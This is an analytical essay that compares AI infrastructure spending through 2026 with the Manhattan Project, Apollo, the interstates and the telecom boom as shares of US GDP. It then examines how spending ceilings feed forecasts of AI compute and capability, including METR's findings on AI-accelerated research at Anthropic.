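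Development spending is better compared with national research spending than with GDP. Americans spent roughly $22 billion on research and development in 1966, from all sources. Apollo cost about $3.8 billion that year including indirect costs, or about 17% of the total, although the Apollo figure includes buildings and operations that don't count as research. The national total now exceeds $900 billion a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined costs of about $100 billion in 2026 would be around a tenth of that, and less after subtracting what they spend on serving customers. Apollo's share is larger than the two labs' combined share, even though they spend far more in 2025 dollars than Apollo did in its peak year.

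Counting workers avoids prices. The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, about 0.2% of the civilians then at work in the United States. The usual estimate for Apollo is 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, or about 0.5%. The two programs took similar shares of GDP, so Apollo used about twice as many people for each percent of output. This is consistent with the bomb project's budget, nearly three-quarters of which went into plant.

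Neither count separates physicists and engineers from construction crews and machine operators, though skilled people were harder to replace. The bomb project could easily get more money, but there were few nuclear physicists to hire. For AI, no public count covers researchers across the main labs, and spending figures can mislead when labs bid against one another for staff. If two labs double a researcher's pay while competing to hire them, development spending rises but the amount of research doesn't.

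### Taxes and shareholders' money

Share of GDP counts a dollar of spending the same whether it came from taxes or company profits. This is correct for measuring what the economy gave up, because an electrician who spends a year wiring a data center can't wire houses that year, whoever pays.

Taxpayers and shareholders give up their money on different terms. People must pay taxes whether or not they approve of the program. Their representatives are supposed to approve it for them, but that safeguard hardly worked for the atomic bomb. According to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and whose account Stine cites, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check in February 1944, and the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions. By contrast, a Meta shareholder who dislikes the company's spending can sell the shares. Shareholders also expect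 their money back with a profit, so investing is closer to saving than to paying a tax. Nobody promised Apollo's taxpayers a financial return, though they received a Moon landing and whatever useful technology came with it.

If the AI buildout loses money, shareholders bear the loss first, then lenders, including the private credit funds behind campuses such as Hyperion. Taxpayers would have paid for Apollo whether it succeeded or failed. This is a reason to regard 1% of GDP in taxes as a greater public burden than 1% in corporate investment.

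People who own no technology shares also bear some of the cost of AI investment. Households pay more when data centers raise electricity prices, and renters pay more when data center construction leads builders to put up fewer apartments. Taxpayers contribute directly through state and local subsidies, often sales tax exemptions on data center equipment, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes. At an illustrative rate of 6%, exempting the $28 billion of computing equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would cost the state about $1.7 billion, and the state would give up a similar sum each time the owner replaced the machines.

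Foreigners also finance part of the investment. When Americans import more servers than they pay for with exports, they borrow from abroad or sell assets to cover the difference. Those purchases take little from American consumption in the year they happen, but interest and profits later go to foreign lenders and owners.

Both public and private money funded the railroads. The federal government subsidized the lines and, according to a Brookings article on federal support for AI infrastructure, required low rates for government freight and passengers in return. Farmers in towns with only one railroad had no such protection and paid what the company could charge, so measuring only construction as a share of GDP leaves out part of what the railroads cost them.

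## The same rules applied to every program

Most of the disagreement between published comparisons comes from treating each program differently. Five rules, applied to all of them, remove much of it.

1. Count only spending inside the United States, because the divisor is American GDP.
2. Divide each year's spending by the same year's GDP, both in nominal dollars. Then convert each year's spending to 2025 dollars with the GDP price index, which treats every program alike (see "Price indexes").
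3. State the program boundary.
4. Count an asset once, when somebody buys it, and leave out the rent that others later pay for it (see "Cloud bills, research spending and training runs").
5. Keep money already spent apart from budgets, guidance and forecasts (see "Company capital expenditure").

Spending figures are gross because the aim is to measure how much each program took from the economy. Railroads are excluded because estimates of their yearly spending are too uncertain.

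### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The calculation is easiest for the Manhattan Project, because its monthly spending records survive. Output for 1942 to 1944 is gross national product, which was then almost the same as GDP, taken from FRED's *Gross National Product*. Output for the last two years is GDP, taken from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)*.

| Year | Spending, millions of dollars | Output, billions of dollars | Percent of output | Price rise to 2025 | Billions of 2025 dollars |
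|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16 | 166.4 | 0.01 | 15.6-fold | 0.2 |
| 1943 | 345 | 203.4 | 0.17 | 14.9-fold | 5.1 |
| 1944 | 939 | 224.8 | 0.42 | 14.5-fold | 13.6 |
| 1945 | 610 | 228.0 | 0.27 | 14.2-fold | 8.6 |
| 1946 | 281 | 227.5 | 0.12 | 12.6-fold | 3.5 |
| Total | 2,191 | – | 0.99 | – | 31 |

The 1944 share is slightly below the 0.44% calculated earlier because BEA has since raised its estimate of wartime output.

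*Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft, lists Apollo's yearly spending for fiscal 1960 to 1969. The figures belong to the same family of tables as the faulty $19.4 billion total, so they are useful mainly for timing. The table below spreads the remaining $3.3 billion evenly over 1970 to 1973.

| Fiscal year | Apollo, billions of dollars | GDP, billions of dollars | Percent of GDP |
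|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 0.16 | 568.6 (1962) | 0.03 |
| 1963 | 0.62 | 600.2 | 0.10 |
| 1964 | 2.24 | 642.3 | 0.35 |
| 1965 | 2.61 | 688.2 | 0.38 |
| 1966 | 2.97 | 757.2 | 0.39 |
| 1967 | 2.92 | 811.7 | 0.36 |
| 1968 | 2.56 | 870.0 | 0.29 |
| 1969 | 2.03 | 949.4 | 0.21 |
| 1970–73 | 3.30 | 1,146.9 (average) | 0.29 |
| Total | 19.4 | – | 2.4 |

Scaling the result up to Dreier's $25.8 billion, which includes indirect costs, gives 3.2%. Using his own yearly data, Dreier calculated in the spreadsheet *Project Apollo 1960* that a program with Apollo's share of the economy would have cost $655.1 billion in 2020, or 3.1% of that year's GDP of $21,375 billion. The first figure is slightly higher mostly because it uses older GDP tables, which don't count research as investment and so give a smaller GDP.

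The same division gives 2.4% for Apollo's direct costs alone and 3.4% for the whole lunar effort, including Gemini and the robotic Moon missions. A cumulative share of about 2.5% therefore covers only the direct program. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022) has the full yearly accounts needed to repeat the calculation, available for download.

Scaling the yearly spending figures to add up to $25.8 billion and converting them with the GDP price index gives $186 billion in 2025 dollars. Starting from Stine's total gives $191 billion, so the common table uses $190 billion.

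### Highways and telecom

Without a complete yearly series for the interstates, total spending can be estimated in two parts. The Journal's average of 0.4% of GDP over the 16 years from 1955 to 1970 gives yearly shares that add up to 6.4%. GDP over those years totaled $10.8 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*, so spending was about $43 billion. That leaves $86 billion of the final $128.9 billion. Spread evenly over 1971 to 1991, the remainder is $4.1 billion a year and adds another 3.4%, for a total of 9.8%. Because the Journal rounded its average, the true figure could be from about 9% to 10%.

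In 2025 dollars, the first part is $336 billion and the second is $301 billion, for a total of $637 billion. Al Jazeera's figure of $620 billion in 2024 dollars is nearly the same, at $638 billion in 2025 dollars.

The peak year is less certain. Authorizations for fiscal 1960, with the states' share added, were $2.4 billion, or 0.47% of GDP. Authorizations were limits on commitments, not payments, but the peak can't have been much lower than 0.47% because the 16-year average was 0.4%.

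The available telecom figures are averages. Van Nieuwerburgh's two drafts estimate that investment from 1996 to 2003 averaged 0.8% and 1.1% of GDP a year, or 6.4% and 8.8% over the eight years. Applying those shares to each year's GDP and converting to 2025 dollars gives $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Investment peaked in 2000 at 1.2% of GDP, or about $123 billion in that year's dollars.

### AI through September 2026

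Estimates of American AI spending differ, so the table gives the AI total as a range. Both ends count spending through September 30, 2026, the last date for which the companies have reported it. American GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, according to FRED. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that GDP was 6.1% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.5% higher in the second. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 6.2%. Growth of 6.3% for the year would put 2026 GDP at about $32.7 trillion.

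Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the higher estimate. The bank's economists started with the hyperscalers' capex and subtracted its 2022 level, reasoning that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They added other companies, left out finance leases where they could to avoid double counting, and used the locations of announced projects to estimate the U.S. share. For 2026, they estimate $581 billion of investment in the United States and $1 trillion worldwide. They put cumulative investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion. This must be a worldwide total, because a U.S. total would imply $1.2 trillion of American spending before 2026, more than the hyperscalers spent worldwide.

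- Worldwide spending from 2023 to 2025 was $1.8 trillion − $1.0 trillion = $0.8 trillion.
- If 58% of it was American, as in 2026, the American part was $465 billion, or about 1.5% of one year's GDP.
- Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $515 billion of a planned $730 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The same fraction of $581 billion is $410 billion, or another 1.3%.
- The total is $875 billion, or 2.8%.

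The lower estimate uses official statistics. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, applied Epoch AI's method and found that AI infrastructure took about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If the share rose in a straight line from zero at the start of 2023, it averaged 0.10% in 2023, 0.37% in 2024 and 0.63% in 2025. The first three quarters of 2026 add 0.65%, for a total of just under 1.8% of one year's GDP, or about $540 billion.

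The straight line is a guess, and spending probably grew slowly at first and faster later. The estimates also differ partly because they cover different spending. Goldman Sachs includes spending by AI-related companies that don't run data centers, while official statistics miss some purchases of computer parts. Goldman Sachs came close to its own 2026 figure in a check based on government data, which is some reason to prefer the upper half of the range.

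### The common table

| Program and boundary | Peak year, percent of GDP | Cumulative, percent of one year's GDP | Total, billions of 2025 dollars | Still in use after ten years, percent of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 31 | 40–60 |
| Apollo, direct and indirect costs, 1960–73 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 190 | Under 20 |
| Interstate construction, to 1991 | About 0.5 | 9–10 | 640 | Nearly all |
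| Telecom, all investment, 1996–2003 | 1.2 | 6–9 | 1,100–1,500 | 33–67 (assumed) |
| AI buildout, January 2023–September 2026 | 0.9–1.7 | 1.8–2.8 | 540–870 | 23–32 (expected) |
| *Projection:* AI buildout, 2025–32 | 3.6 or more | 29 | 9,200–9,500 | 23–32 (expected) |

The AI peak is the rate for the first nine months of 2026, and the dollar totals assume that 2026 prices are 3% above those of 2025.

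The figures in the last column are the roughest. For the Manhattan Project, Wellerstein gives plant costs of $458 million for K-25 and $340 million for Hanford, which together account for 42% of the $1.89 billion spent through 1945. Both plants were still running a decade later. Including all plant costs except those of Y-12, whose separators shut down in 1946, raises the share to 57%. For Apollo, ground facilities, salaries and overhead made up 20% of the cost, but the salaries left nothing to reuse.

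Cables and ducts last for decades, but telecom companies replace switches and other electronics much sooner. How they split their spending between the two isn't known, so the table uses an assumed share of a third to two-thirds for cables and ducts. No AI data center from this boom is ten years old, so the AI range is based on the assumption that buildings and power systems will last that long and servers won't. Buildings and power are 32% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, while construction is 23% of the rough spending estimate from official statistics.

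### The projection on its own line

Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion averages 3.63% of GDP over eight years, so at least one year must reach that level. Assuming 2.5% inflation, the total in 2025 dollars is $9.5 trillion if spending is the same every year and $9.2 trillion if it rises steadily. The row can't be added to the one above it, because both include 2025 and most of 2026.

Other forecasts are much lower. Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, where its forecast ends. If the share then stayed at 2.8% through 2032, the cumulative total from 2023 would be about 20%. The $4 trillion implied by BloombergNEF's capacity forecast is about 11%, before any rise in costs. Including forecast spending after September 2026, the buildout would therefore be between slightly larger than the interstates and three times their size.

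### Changing one rule at a time

The next table shows the cumulative share of GDP when one rule changes and the others stay the same. A dash means that the change doesn't affect the program or that the program has no comparable figure.

| Rule changed | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Interstates | Telecom | AI to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.1 | 9–10 | 6–9 | 1.8–2.8 |
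| All of NASA instead of Apollo | – | 5.9 | – | – | – |
| Worldwide capex instead of American | – | – | – | – | 4.5 |
| Development spending only | 1.0 | 3.1 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Only what is in use after ten years | 0.4–0.6 | Under 0.6 | 9–10 | 2–6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Only growth above the earlier level | – | – | – | Up to 2.4 | – |

NASA as a whole spent $49.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. If that spending had followed Apollo's timing, its share would be 3.1% × 49.4 ÷ 25.8 = 5.9%. The peak-year share would rise to 0.78%, still slightly below the low end of the AI range.

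The hyperscalers' worldwide capex was 0.6% of American GDP in 2023, 0.8% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025. Analysts expected $794 billion for 2026, and the share for the first nine months adds 1.7%, for a total of 4.5%. On that total, AI is well ahead of Apollo, but it is slightly behind if only American spending is counted. Goldman Sachs warns that the $794 billion overstates American AI investment by about $200 billion and understates the worldwide total by about the same amount.

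**Development spending only.** OpenAI and Anthropic's combined costs in 2025 were $44 billion, or 0.14% of GDP. Anthropic's costs for the first nine months of 2026, plus three-quarters of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute, add 0.22%. Adding a little for earlier years brings the total to about 0.4%. This includes the cost of serving customers but leaves out Google, Meta and other developers. Even if including them doubled the total, AI development would be smaller than the Manhattan Project, which was about 1% of GDP. AI development is larger if the bomb project's factories don't count as development, because Los Alamos and the separate research budget were only 8% of the project's spending, or about 0.08% of GDP. Highways and telecom are excluded because both mostly deployed technology that already worked.

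**What remains after ten years.** Multiplying each program's cumulative share by the fraction that remains after ten years, the last column of the common table, gives a simple measure of net investment. AI's share falls to between 0.4% and 0.9%, level with the Manhattan Project and perhaps Apollo, while the interstates' share barely changes. This test is harsh on AI because the boom is less than four years old. Most of the purchases are recent, so about 80% of the value of AI spending to date is still on the books if servers are depreciated over five years and buildings over 25.

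**Growth above the earlier level.** The telecom row includes what the industry would have invested without a boom, but the AI row leaves out ordinary computer spending. By Slok's figures, the telecom boom added only 0.4 points to a starting share of about 0.8%. If Van Nieuwerburgh's higher average of 1.1% is right, the excess was at most 0.3 points a year, or 2.4% over eight years. AI spending has reached about that much in half the time.

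The opposite correction is to include ordinary computer spending in the AI row. Juniewicz estimates that spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP in early 2026, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022 and above telecom's 1.2% peak. AI is ahead of telecom in annual terms with either correction. Vanguard compared AI with four earlier investment cycles and found that AI investment's share of GDP was generally rising more steeply. Apricitas also counts all software and gets a total of 3.5% of GDP, but much of that software has little to do with AI.

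Using a different price index changes only the dollar column. Even the highest conversions, $309 billion for Apollo and about $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, are below the low AI figure of $540 billion. The interstates, at $640 billion, fall inside the AI range. If consumer prices raised their total by about a third, as they do Apollo's, it would be about $840 billion, which is still inside the range, so no index settles whether the interstate or AI total is larger.

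### Which rankings hold

The interstates have the largest cumulative share of GDP among the completed programs and AI spending to date. They stay first under all of these changes except counting only development, which excludes them. They lead telecom narrowly under the common rules and by a wide margin when only lasting assets count. Apollo took a larger share than the Manhattan Project under every gross measure and every index. That order becomes uncertain only when counting just the assets that remained in use, because the Manhattan Project left working factories and Apollo left mostly ground facilities.

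AI spending in 2026 is a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project, Apollo or the interstates took in their biggest years. This is true even if all of NASA's spending is counted instead of Apollo's alone. The comparison reverses only if AI spending is limited to the two labs' own costs, which are about 0.3% of GDP a year.

The cumulative ranking of AI against Apollo depends much more on what is counted. AI is behind Apollo under the common rules but ahead if worldwide capex is included. If only Apollo's direct costs are counted, its figure is 2.4%, which is within the AI range. Continued AI spending will probably settle the ranking, since another quarter at the planned rate would add about half a percentage point to the higher AI estimate and take it past Apollo's 3.1%.

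The projected buildout to 2032 would equal 29% of one year's GDP, about three times the size of the interstates. But after ten years only 23% to 32% of that spending would still be in use. That is roughly 7% to 9% of a year's GDP, no more than what remained of the highways.

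## From spending to computing power to capability

Capability arrival is the date when AI systems can first do a given kind of task. A forecaster needs four claims to predict that date from the size of a budget.

1. A dollar buys a known amount of compute.
2. A known part of that compute goes to training new models and to research.
3. More compute, combined with better algorithms, produces more capable models.
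4. Spending grows quickly until it reaches some limiting share of GDP, and after that only as fast as the economy.

Together they give the size of the largest training run in each coming year. The forecaster then looks for the year when that run exceeds the compute the capability seems to require. The historical programs matter only for the limiting share, as evidence of how much a rich country will spend on one goal.

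### Ceilings from the bomb and the Moon program

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months and had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for that growth. He took the US government as the richest possible buyer and set its limit at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, for one experiment. He based this limit on his estimates that spending peaked at about 1% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% for NASA in the Apollo years. The largest experiment then, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost roughly $10 million. If the trends of the time continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and reach the limit in five to six years.

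The 1% figure is too high. Carey's source divided the Manhattan Project's three-year cost by the GDP of 1945 alone, but the project took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. With a ceiling of 0.4%, or $80 billion, his trend could continue for 4.4 to 5.4 years instead of 4.9 to 6.0. Overstating the project's share of GDP by a factor of 2.5 therefore lengthened the estimate by about half a year.

The trend never got near either ceiling. A 2021 note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. OpenAI's final training runs in the year to March 2025 cost about $500 million in total, a four-hundredth of Carey's limit. Carey had presented his dates as the latest at which growth could end and wrote that the trend might stop sooner, so events did not contradict him.

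Carey also compared the trend with a biological milestone, the computation needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of childhood. The median estimate he used was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and he expected experiments to reach that within 3.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so training runs came close to the milestone about three years late. Grok 3 could not learn everything an eighteen-year-old can, but Carey's comparison applied only if the algorithm was as efficient as the brain's, and nobody knew how far real algorithms were from that.

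The best-known version of the argument is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the cap on the precedent of megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. On that path, a single run would cost about $180 billion in 2040 and reach the cap a few years later.

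In a review excerpted on the wiki page *Manhattan Project*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether anyone would really pay $100 billion to train one AI. He noted that the bomb project's peak share of GDP would be about that much today. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives Cotra's median date as 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar describe her output more narrowly, as the probability that the required compute would be attainable in a given year. Turning that compute into capability would still depend on someone using it well.

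Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that investing $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027 would be dramatic but not unprecedented. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he put peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year, and called that surprisingly small. He noted that British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of a year's GDP over the decade, and that wartime borrowing had exceeded 100%. He equated $1 trillion with 3% of GDP, but that figure divides worldwide investment by American GDP.

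| Forecast | What the money pays for | Assumed spending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | One experiment | $200 billion by 2023–24 if the trend held | About $500 million for a year of OpenAI's final runs |
| Cotra, 2020 | One training run | $1 billion in 2025 | The same $500 million, spread over several models |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | All AI investment worldwide | $500 billion in 2026, $1 trillion by 2027 | About $1 trillion in 2026, by Goldman Sachs' estimate |

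Cotra's starting estimate of the cost of a final training run was fairly close, if a little high. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment in 2026 looked extravagant in 2024 but was too low by half. The results don't conflict, because a final training run is a very small part of AI investment.

American AI investment in 2026 is about 1.8% of GDP on Goldman Sachs' estimate, well above the 1% that Carey and Cotra allowed for a single project. Their ceiling for one training run, which would be more than $300 billion today, remains untested. It was not a strong estimate of a limit, because spending on both programs fell when the main building and development work was done, before either had reached the most the country could afford. Private investment is limited instead by how long shareholders and lenders keep expecting a return.

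### A national project, step by step

In July 2025, Epoch AI used the historical shares to size a hypothetical national AI project. It assumed spending of 0.8% of GDP, the peak for NASA as a whole, or $244 billion a year for three years, and asked how large a training run that would buy. At the time, Nvidia's H100 chips performed about 22 billion 16-bit operations a second for each dollar they cost.

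| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending each year | $244 billion |
| Left for hardware after a fifth goes to other costs | $195 billion |
| Speed of the first year's chips | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Speed of the second year's, with 30% more per dollar | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| Speed of the third year's, with another 30% | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| All the chips together | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Operations in 100 days at full speed | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
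| Operations at 40% of full speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubled, because 8-bit numbers take half the work | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The training run would be about 300 times the size of Grok 3's, which Epoch AI judged to be around two years ahead of schedule. A second method, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales in the United States, gave 27 million H100-equivalent chips and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The published headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two methods' estimates.

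Apollo without the rest of NASA took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, so the budget falls to $122 billion a year. Every later step is a multiplication, so the run also halves, to 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which means it doubles in six months. Choosing the wrong Apollo therefore costs the forecast about half a year. In general, an error by a factor k moves the date by

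Δt = ln k ÷ ln g

where g is the factor by which compute grows in a year. The same formula shows which of Epoch AI's assumptions matter most.

| Assumption changed | Size of the run | Shift in its date |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone, 0.4% of GDP | Half | 6 months later |
| Apollo with indirect costs, 0.5% | 38% smaller | 4 months later |
| Chips improve 49% a year instead of 30% | 18% larger | 1 month earlier |
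| Hardware is two-thirds of the cost instead of 80% | 17% smaller | 2 months later |
| Final run gets a tenth of a year's compute instead of 100 days' worth | 2.7 times smaller | 9 months later |
| Companies don't pool their chips | 4 to 5 times smaller | 12 to 14 months later |

The 49% is Epoch AI's later measurement of how fast chips improve per dollar (see "Price indexes"). The tenth is roughly the share of OpenAI's 2024 research and training spending that went to final runs. That change and the last one in the table both concern who controls the chips and what they run, and they move the date further than the historical budget does.

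Measurement errors that reverse a historical ranking may have little effect on a compute forecast. Counting worldwide capex instead of American AI investment multiplies the AI total by 1.6 to 2.5, which moves AI from behind Apollo to ahead of it. Training compute grows by the same factor in four to eight months.

A rough estimate of spending is good enough only while compute grows quickly. If spending has reached its ceiling and compute grows only through better chips, at 30% a year, halving the budget delays the same training run by 2.6 years. A crude estimate of the ceiling as a share of GDP is therefore good enough for forecasts with short timelines, but Cotra's forecast, with a median near the middle of the century, depended much more on the ceiling.

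The share of compute that goes to research is also not certain enough to support the argument. The latest figures are about three-quarters at OpenAI in 2024 and 60% at Anthropic in 2025. If the share fell from Anthropic's 60% to 30% as customers multiplied, the research budget would lose another six months of growth.

### If compute growth slows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon.

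Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used in training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms, which acts as a multiplier on training compute. The second equation comes from the economics of research. Experiments improve algorithms, and ideas may get harder to find as the algorithms get better, at a rate that β sets. (The exponent k is how strongly progress responds to more experiments.) If training and experimental compute grow together, then over time

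growth of Y = γ × (1 + k/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because it slows both the training runs and the experiments that improve the algorithms.

Whitfill and his colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives 2.8 times the time horizon. They take k/β to be about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values imply that the time horizon doubles in just under seven months, which matches the record. If spending stopped growing and chips improved by 30% a year, they imply it would double about every three years.

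To test the equation, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for models that had too little training data for their size. The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. It covers only two families, they inferred the Qwen time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

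The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, which kept compute growing at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under this projection, a time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the leveling off is real, even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

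The labs' compute spending shows no such slowdown yet. Anthropic's is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the world's AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. A lab whose compute quadruples while the total grows 2.6-fold increases its share by about half each year. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, so if its share grew by half each year, it would need every AI chip in the world by about the end of 2030. Its growth would have to slow toward the growth rate of the total supply long before then.

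The supply of computing power takes longer to expand as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the lead times.

| Investment by one lab | What it has to do | Wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
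| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory significantly | 2 |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

If a company wants to see whether one expansion pays off before it orders the next, it has to wait longer each time. The last line of the table is close to 1% of American GDP, so a lab that tried to spend Cotra's ceiling on compute would have to start four or five years in advance. Lead times would probably slow it down before the size of the economy did.

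### When AI does the research

Whitfill and his colleagues leave research labor out of their model, so AI systems that did research couldn't speed up progress without more chips. This assumption rules out what researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on the same hardware. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes two successors to Cotra's model that include this feedback, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both keep her method of setting the compute requirement but split AI research into many tasks. In both models, AI takes over more of the tasks as effective compute grows, and progress accelerates.

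For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

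The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without people, less than a year away. One company's recent pace is too little evidence for that forecast, but the acceleration itself is harder to dismiss. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible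 that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, since ideas are useless until somebody tests them. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

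software progress ∝ (research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

With an exponent of 0.55 on labor, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labor and computing power doubles the pace. Doubling the pace with labor alone would take 3.5 times as much labor. After accounting for the added chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration. Multiplying METR's 80% by labor's exponent gives 44%, which is consistent with that estimate.

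The equation of Whitfill and his colleagues supports the same conclusion. They estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as training compute has grown. If capability improved twice as fast while compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve nearly 50-fold a year, about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR measured benchmark progress at Anthropic, not time horizons across the industry, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, a 50-fold gain is a lot to attribute to software and AI labor alone, and Tadepalli's explanation requires a smaller gain from them.

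How much spending still matters for capability depends on what drives the speed-up in research. If AI labor drives it, a ceiling on spending would delay capabilities far less than the slowdown model predicts. If research compute drives much of it, the labs' budgets remain a good guide to capability, and a doubling of the research pace would roughly cancel a halving of compute growth.

The falling cost of existing abilities further weakens the link between spending and capability. Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold fall each year comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which measured the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), called this four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times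 faster than that of computing. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the decline, on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes mostly from better models and software. At that rate, a task that costs $100 to do with AI today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two.

The cost of reaching a given score falls faster on some tests than on others. One earlier study reviewed in *The Price of Progress* found it falling 24.5-fold a year on a set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a competition exam. The arrival of a new ability depends on the first model to reach a new score. That model usually costs more than its predecessors, so a limit on spending would delay new abilities much more than it would delay the spread of existing ones.

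### Time, power, prices and useful work

Money cannot shorten every step. Epoch AI concedes that scaling up normally requires successive trial runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and far more human effort than expected. Going from Grok 3 to the national project's 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in tenfold steps would take three runs. At 100 days each, the runs would take about ten months, not counting the time to study the results and fix problems. Since the project's chips arrive over three years, many of the trials could overlap with the purchases. The delay would therefore probably be months, though a failed run would lengthen it.

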